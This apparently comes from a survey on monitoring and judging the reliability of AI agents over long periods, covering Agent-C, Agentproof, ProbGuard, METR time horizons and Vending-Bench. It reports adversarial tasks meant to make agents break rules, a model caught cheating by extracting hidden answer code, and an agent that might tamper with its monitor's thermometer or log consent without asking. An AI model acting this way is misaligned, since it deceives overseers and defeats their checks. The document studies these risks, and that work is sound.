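The tests of Agent-C used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, with 115 for a shop and 50 for an airline. The tests also included 17 additional adversarial tasks in each setting, in which the user tries to get the agent to break a rule.

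| Claude Sonnet 4.5 on shop tasks | Without Agent-C | With Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the rules, ordinary tasks | 93.0% | 100% |
| Followed the rules and completed the task, ordinary tasks | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Followed the rules, adversarial tasks | 23.5% | 100% |
| Did what the attacker wanted, adversarial tasks | 29.4% | 0% |

Agent-C's design guarantees compliance if the rules and the information about the tools are correct, so the 100% scores mainly confirm that the implementation works. The agent also completed slightly more tasks, which is a more informative result. With Qwen3-32B, a weaker open-weight model, the share of shop tasks it completed within the rules rose from 25.5% to 53.3%. But Qwen3-32B took 44% longer on ordinary tasks with Agent-C.

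Agent-C also illustrates Schneider's limit. Suppose a rule requires the agent to close any file it opens. The agent could still close the file at any point during the session, so Agent-C has no reason to block a call. If the model tries to finish with the file open, Agent-C ends the session with an error but doesn't close the file. Its main correctness theorem covers only sessions that end without such an error.

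In the store room, Agent-C could block a call to switch off the compressor while the room is too warm. But it checks the agent only when the agent generates something, so it would do nothing about an agent that slept while the room got warm. Kamath and colleagues also assume that no other process changes the state of the tools. This may be nearly true of a customer database during one conversation, but it is not true of a store room, where the weather and an open door can change the temperature.

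*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) mainly checks agents before they run. Many agents follow an explicit graph of steps, such as "classify the email, draft a reply, send it". Agentproof extracts this graph from the program and looks for paths that break a rule. It can also use the same rules to monitor a running agent. Its rule language has seven forms and covers only safety properties, but it can express all 15 policies that Xavier and colleagues defined. This suggests that safety properties are enough for many policies in this setting, though the evidence is limited because the same people wrote both the policies and the language.

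They also built the 18 test workflows themselves. Of these, 27% had structural defects, such as a step with no way out, and 55% broke a rule requiring human review. They don't offer these figures as estimates of how common such problems are in real systems.

One of Agentproof's structural checks would be wrong for many maintenance goals. It requires every step the agent can reach to have a path to an exit, so a loop with no exit counts as a defect. This makes sense for an agent that has to answer an email. But a program that reads a thermometer, sets a compressor and repeats forever would fail the check, even though it does what the manager wants.

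### Predicting a breach

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) is designed to warn that an agent is likely to break a rule before it does. One example is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. A monitor that gave no warning until the tenth minute would leave the robot no time to get back.

ProbGuard describes each situation by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. It uses recorded runs to estimate how often each combination of facts leads to each of the others, then calculates the chance that the agent will never reach an unsafe state. If this chance falls below a threshold, ProbGuard either stops the agent or adds a warning to the model's prompt.

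Wang and colleagues tested it on simulated household tasks carried out by GPT-4o mini, which is now an old model.

| ProbGuard's response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the model | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

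The strictest setting prevented most unsafe runs but also most of the work. Warning the model let far more tasks continue but also allowed more unsafe runs. For a maintenance goal, a warning has the further advantage of keeping the agent running.

ProbGuard was also tested on a driving simulator, with rules such as stopping within a time limit at a red light. It raised an alarm before the violation in all seven scenarios. At a threshold of 0.3 it gave no false alarms on safe runs, but its warnings came from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds before the violation. Higher thresholds gave earlier warnings in some scenarios, up to 38.66 seconds ahead, but the false alarm rate rose to 75% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7.

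These predictions came from 30 recorded runs for each task or scenario. Wang and colleagues calculate that a formal guarantee would need between 185 and about 100,000 runs, depending on the task and the kind of guarantee. The guarantee would still depend on the assumption that the chosen facts capture everything relevant to what happens next.

An indefinite goal poses another problem, because ProbGuard usually calculates the chance of staying safe forever. If the compressor has a constant hazard of 0.001 a day that nobody can remove, that chance is zero, and the monitor will raise an alarm at once whatever the threshold. The chance of getting through the next 30 days is 97%, which is much more useful to know. ProbGuard can use a time limit like this, and a manager with an indefinite goal would need one. She could have the monitor recalculate the 30-day chance every day.

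ProbGuard checks conditions in the world, such as whether a stove is on, but only within single tasks. Agent-C and Agentproof mostly check the order of an agent's steps within a session or workflow. None of these experiments tested whether an agent could keep a condition true for months.

### What the monitor can't see

The verdicts above assume that the monitor can determine whether p is true at each step. Wang and colleagues note that traditional runtime monitoring usually makes this assumption. In the store room, though, the monitor receives only the thermometer's reading. If the thermometer is stuck at 3 °C, an LTL monitor for □p will never report a violation, however warm the room gets.

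Suppose instead that the thermometer works but can be wrong by up to 0.3 °C. A reading below 4.7 °C shows that the room is cold, and a reading of 5.3 °C or more shows that it is warm. Between those readings, it could be either. The monitor should report a definite violation only at 5.3 °C or above, but a cautious manager would want a warning from 4.7 °C. The shield would have to take over at 4.5 °C instead of 4.8 °C.

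Occasional large errors are worse for an indefinite goal, because one false warm reading makes the verdict on □p permanently false. If a thermometer that reports once a minute gives a false warm reading one time in 100,000, it will do so about five times a year. If the errors are independent, the monitor has a 99.5% chance of wrongly reporting a violation within the first year. With two independent thermometers, the manager could require both to read warm before the monitor reports a violation, which lowers the chance of a false report to about 0.005% a year. But if one thermometer got stuck at 3 °C, the monitor would miss every real breach.

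The conditions that matter may be even harder to observe with language-model agents. Some of the shop's rules require the customer's consent. For these, Kamath and colleagues added a tool called *action_confirmed*, which records in the trace that the customer has approved. Agent-C can check that the agent called this tool before going ahead, but the rule is still satisfied if the agent calls it without asking the customer.

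A second language model could read the conversation and judge whether the customer really agreed, but such judges make mistakes too. Kamath and colleagues also tested DynaGuard, a model that checks an agent against rules written in English. With Qwen3-32B on the ordinary shop tasks, the agent followed the rules 77% of the time and completed under 10% of the tasks while following them.

The agent may also be able to influence what the monitor sees. An agent that can put the monitor's thermometer in iced water can keep the logged temperature low while the room is warm, so the monitor should have a thermometer that the agent can't reach.

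## What does a long record without failure show?

Suppose the monitor's thermometer is accurate, the agent can't tamper with it, and it has recorded no warm readings in 30 days. The verdict on □p is still "inconclusive", but the manager has learned something about the hazard, because an agent that let the room get warm every other day would be very unlikely to produce such a log. How small a hazard can she infer from it, and how far ahead can she rely on the agent?

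### As long again, at even odds

Treat each day as one step, and suppose that every day has the same hazard h, whatever happened on the others. The chance of n clean days is then (1 − h)^n. If a hazard makes this chance less than 5%, it is hard to square with a clean record, so statisticians use the value at which the chance equals 5% as a 95% upper bound:

h = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 30 clean days, the bound is about 10% a day, or one failure every ten days. Counting in minutes gives 43,200 steps and a bound of about 0.007% a minute, which is still one failure every ten days. The manager can rule out only hazards that would cause more than about three failures over the length of the record, however finely she divides it.

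To predict how the agent will do next, she also needs a view of the hazard from before the record began. Suppose she thought every value of h between 0 and 1 equally likely. Averaged over those values, the chance of n clean days is 1/(n + 1), and the chance of n + m clean days is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of m more clean days after n clean ones:

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

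After 30 days without a failure, the chance of one more is 97%, the chance of 30 more is 51%, and the chance of another year is 8%. After n days without a failure, the chance of n more is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is close to one half when n is large. The chance that the room stays cold forever is zero, however long the record.

That zero comes from her starting assumption, which spread her belief evenly over all hazards and so gave no weight to a hazard of exactly zero. Suppose instead that she starts with a 10% belief that the hazard is exactly zero, and measures hazard per minute. If she spreads the other 90% evenly over all values, 30 days without failure raise the 10% to 99.98%. If she thinks the only alternative is a hazard of one in a million per minute, the same 30 days raise it to only 10.4%. The results differ because a month without failure nearly rules out agents that fail often,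 but is hardly any evidence against one that fails about once every two years.

A log also records near misses. A room that never rose above 3.1 °C looks safer than one that reached 4.9 °C ten times. But near misses warn only of failures that build up gradually, and the failures of Byl and Tedrake's rimless wheel usually didn't build up that way.

### A billion hours

Engineers of safety-critical software met this problem decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *“Validation of ultra-high dependability…” – 20 years on*, recall requirements that some systems have a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. By the 3/n rule, a test would need three billion hours without failure to support that figure, which is about 342,000 years, or 342 years with a thousand copies running in parallel. Even a 50% chance of another billion hours without failure would require about a billion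 such hours first, assuming no prior view of the hazard.

The requirements led Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), to examine what evidence could support such claims. They considered testing, models of a system's structure, and good engineering practice, and concluded that combining them can justify a claim of higher dependability, but not one as high as the requirements demand. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) reached a similar conclusion and rejected two shortcuts. It showed that one of them, extrapolating from the falling failure rate as programmers fix bugs, still needs far too much testing.

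The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program, so that the system fails only if the versions fail together. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 uses, independently, both fail together once in ten billion. But if there is a 1% chance that one fails when the other does, they fail together once in ten million, a thousand times as often. Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can justify assuming independence at failure rates this low, and that testing for it would take as long as testing the whole system.

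According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest safety level, but also states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

A store room doesn't need to meet aircraft standards, but even a modest claim about it requires a long record. To show that the room gets warm less than once in ten years, the manager would need 30 years in which it never got warm.

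The most promising reply is to use evidence from outside the record. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a design that makes the calculation simple. It pairs a complicated main system with a backup simple enough that it may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail. For the store room, the main system could be the agent, and the backup could be a short program that runs the compressor at 4.8 °C. Suppose the agent fails on one day in 1,000, and an engineer who has checked the program is 99% sure that it is perfect. In the worst case, an imperfect backup fails every time the agent does. The chance of a warm room on a given day is then at most 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000, provided that her doubts about the backup have nothing to do with how often the agent fails.

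This matters even more for an endless goal, because a constant hazard of one in 100,000 would make failure certain in the long run. Here, though, the 1% is doubt about whether the backup has a flaw, and if it has none now, it will never develop one. So the room has at least a 99% chance of staying cold forever, which a clean record alone could not have shown, however long it was. The argument covers only the program's logic, and the compressor will still wear out.

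### Do AI agents have a half-life?

The best-known figures on how AI agents' failures depend on time come from tasks that an agent can finish. For *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the evaluation non-profit METR timed skilled people on software tasks, or estimated how long they would need, and gave AI agents the same tasks. A model's 50% horizon is the task length, in human time, at which a fitted curve predicts a 50% chance of success. Its 80% horizon is defined the same way.

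Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that each agent has a constant hazard per minute of human time. This would happen if tasks were long chains of subtasks and one failed subtask ruined the whole. Doubling the length of a task would then square the chance of success, and the 50% horizon would be the agent's half-life. The 80% horizon would be

ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32

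times as long as the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one seventieth as long.

The table compares this prediction with measured values. The first row is from Ord's paper, which takes it from METR's original study. The others are from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which copies them from METR's data file.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | 80% horizon if the hazard were constant |
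|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 | 19 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 0.17 | 95 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 0.19 | 114 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 0.10 | 232 minutes |

In a March 2026 note on its modelling, METR (2026) estimates Opus 4.6's time horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes for a 50% success rate, and its figures imply about 70 minutes for 80%. The 95% intervals are wide, running from 5.3 to 60.6 hours at 50% and from 27 to 170 minutes at 80%.

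A lower ratio means that a user has to shorten the task more to gain the same reliability. To raise Opus 4.6's success rate from 50% to 80%, tasks have to be a tenth as long, whereas a constant hazard would predict a third as long. Opus 4.6 also has twice the 50% horizon of GPT-5.2 but almost the same 80% horizon, so a model can have a longer 50% horizon without being more reliable on short tasks.

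One explanation is that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Hamilton (2026) fitted a Weibull survival curve to METR's data. Its shape parameter is below 1 if the hazard falls with time. The estimates were below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. This persuaded Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, to drop the assumption of a constant hazard in February 2026. A shape of 0.6 would give a ratio of about 0.15.

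Another explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, a possibility Ord had raised in 2025. Store rooms can differ in the same way. Suppose half of a group of rooms have a constant hazard of 1% a day and the other half 0.1%. On the first day, the average hazard is 0.55%. After a year, almost all the rooms that have never been warm are ones with the lower hazard, and the average hazard among them is 0.13%, though no room has become safer.

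Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves like METR's can't distinguish these explanations. Whenever the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, the hazard within each task could be falling, constant or rising, depending on how tasks differ. Repeated runs of the same task help, because if the agent nearly always succeeds at some tasks and nearly always fails at others, the variation comes from differences between tasks. Zhao cites a count by Nguyen and Fithian, who found that the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

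Using such runs, Zhao finds no model for which the data show a falling hazard. For five leading models in METR's older data, the analysis favours a hazard that rises over at least part of the task, but only under assumptions that can't be tested with the data. In the newer data, the result depends on whether METR measured or estimated how long the tasks take humans. Experiments that stop the same task at several lengths would be needed for a firmer answer.

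The low ratio may also be partly an artefact of METR's method. METR fits a type of curve that puts success near 100% on very short tasks, so a few failures there flatten the whole curve. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

The result also depends on how evaluators score cheating. METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on its tasks, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The model's 50% horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours when METR counted it as success, and METR considered neither figure robust.

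### Finishing a task is not keeping a condition

All of these are tasks to complete rather than conditions to maintain. A 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can look after a store room for 12 hours, or that it will fail soon after. METR stresses that a horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can act alone. Nor would METR count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task. An update in November 2026 added much longer and more open-ended tasks, including designing new evaluations (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026), but these also have an end.

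The language model that checks the room every ten minutes has a very easy task, but does it 52,560 times a year. If errors are independent, the model needs an error rate of about one in 500,000 checks to have a 90% chance of a year without an error. METR doesn't report horizons even for 99% reliability, because measuring them would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), could not measure horizons confidently even at 95%.

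On the other hand, if the model wrongly leaves the compressor off at 3 °C, the next call may turn it on before the room reaches 5 °C. So the chance of a breach depends more on whether the agent repeats the same mistake several times in a row than on how often it makes one.

### Running a business until something goes wrong

Simulated businesses come closer to maintenance. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a language model runs a vending machine and has to order products, keep the machine stocked and deal with continuing fees. Claude 3.5 Sonnet managed this well in its best run, but its shortest run lasted only about 18 simulated days. In that run, the model treated an order as delivered before it had arrived, so the sub-agent it sent to restock the machine had nothing to put in it. The model then looked for a support team that didn't exist, sent increasingly urgent emails,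 announced that it was closing the business, and complained when the fees continued.

The first mistake was small, and waiting for the delivery would have corrected it. The model instead decided that its open-ended task had ended, and that decision caused the damage. In an agent program, this would be the "impossibility" exit, triggered by a false belief. A manager who had seen only the best run would have had no reason to expect it.

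Later simulations are longer and more varied. *AutoVend* (2026) lists several, including Vending-Bench 2, which lasts a simulated year and has an "Arena" version in which several agents compete, each running one machine. Others simulate a supermarket, or up to four online stores that share a warehouse. Most of these simulations judge an agent mainly by how much money it makes, which is a poor measure of whether it kept a condition true. An agent could leave its machine empty for all of March and still end the year with a healthy profit. *AutoVend* similarly criticizes final outcomes for revealing little about why agents succeed or fail.

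An agent can also keep working but gradually stop pursuing its original goal, which researchers call goal drift. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal in their instructions and measured drift over interactions of more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments). Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted very little. Arike and colleagues think their simulated environment was too simple to measure drift reliably in such a capable model, so they don't take this as proof that it keeps its goals, and they recommend longer and more complex tasks. Even a long record without failure is weak evidence if the test was unlikely to produce a failure.

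### When the next month is unlike the last

Both the 3/n bound and the one-half result assume that failures are independent and equally likely at every step. If the manager's 30 days without failure were in January, they show little about July. Test conditions can also differ from those in real use. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data released by OpenAI and Google, that agents handle much shorter tasks in those companies' messier real work than benchmark horizons suggest.

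The agent may also change. If its developer replaces the underlying model, the old record describes a different agent. The manager can still consider that record, since the new model may be similar, but she can't simply add it to the new one. If she counts only the days since the last update and updates come every 60 days, her upper bound on the failure rate never gets below one failure every 20 days.

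A language model's behaviour depends on the text it has accumulated, so the same model may behave differently at its thousandth step than at its first. In one *BioBlue* trial, the model began to fail only after about 40 steps, so a thousand separate tests of 30 steps might all have shown no failure.

Running many agents at once has a similar weakness. Suppose 100 store rooms each have a clean ten-day record. That is 1,000 clean room-days, so if the rooms fail independently and their hazard is constant, the bound is 0.3% a day for each room. But if all the rooms use the same model and the main danger is a fault that would hit every room on the same day, the manager has seen only ten independent days, and the bound on that danger is 26% a day. If the agents' memory fills up on day 11, ten-day records can't show what happens then, however many there are.

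Some dangers will probably be missing from the record. A flood with a 10% chance of happening each year has a 90% chance of not appearing in a year's log, in which case the log won't show how the agent copes with one. The manager can wait for such events, or she can stage the ones she has thought of. If she cuts the power 300 times under realistic conditions and the agent keeps the room cold every time, the bound on its chance of failing in a power cut is 1%. With two power cuts a year, they would then cause at most about one failure every 50 years, a claim that would otherwise take 150 years of clean records to support.
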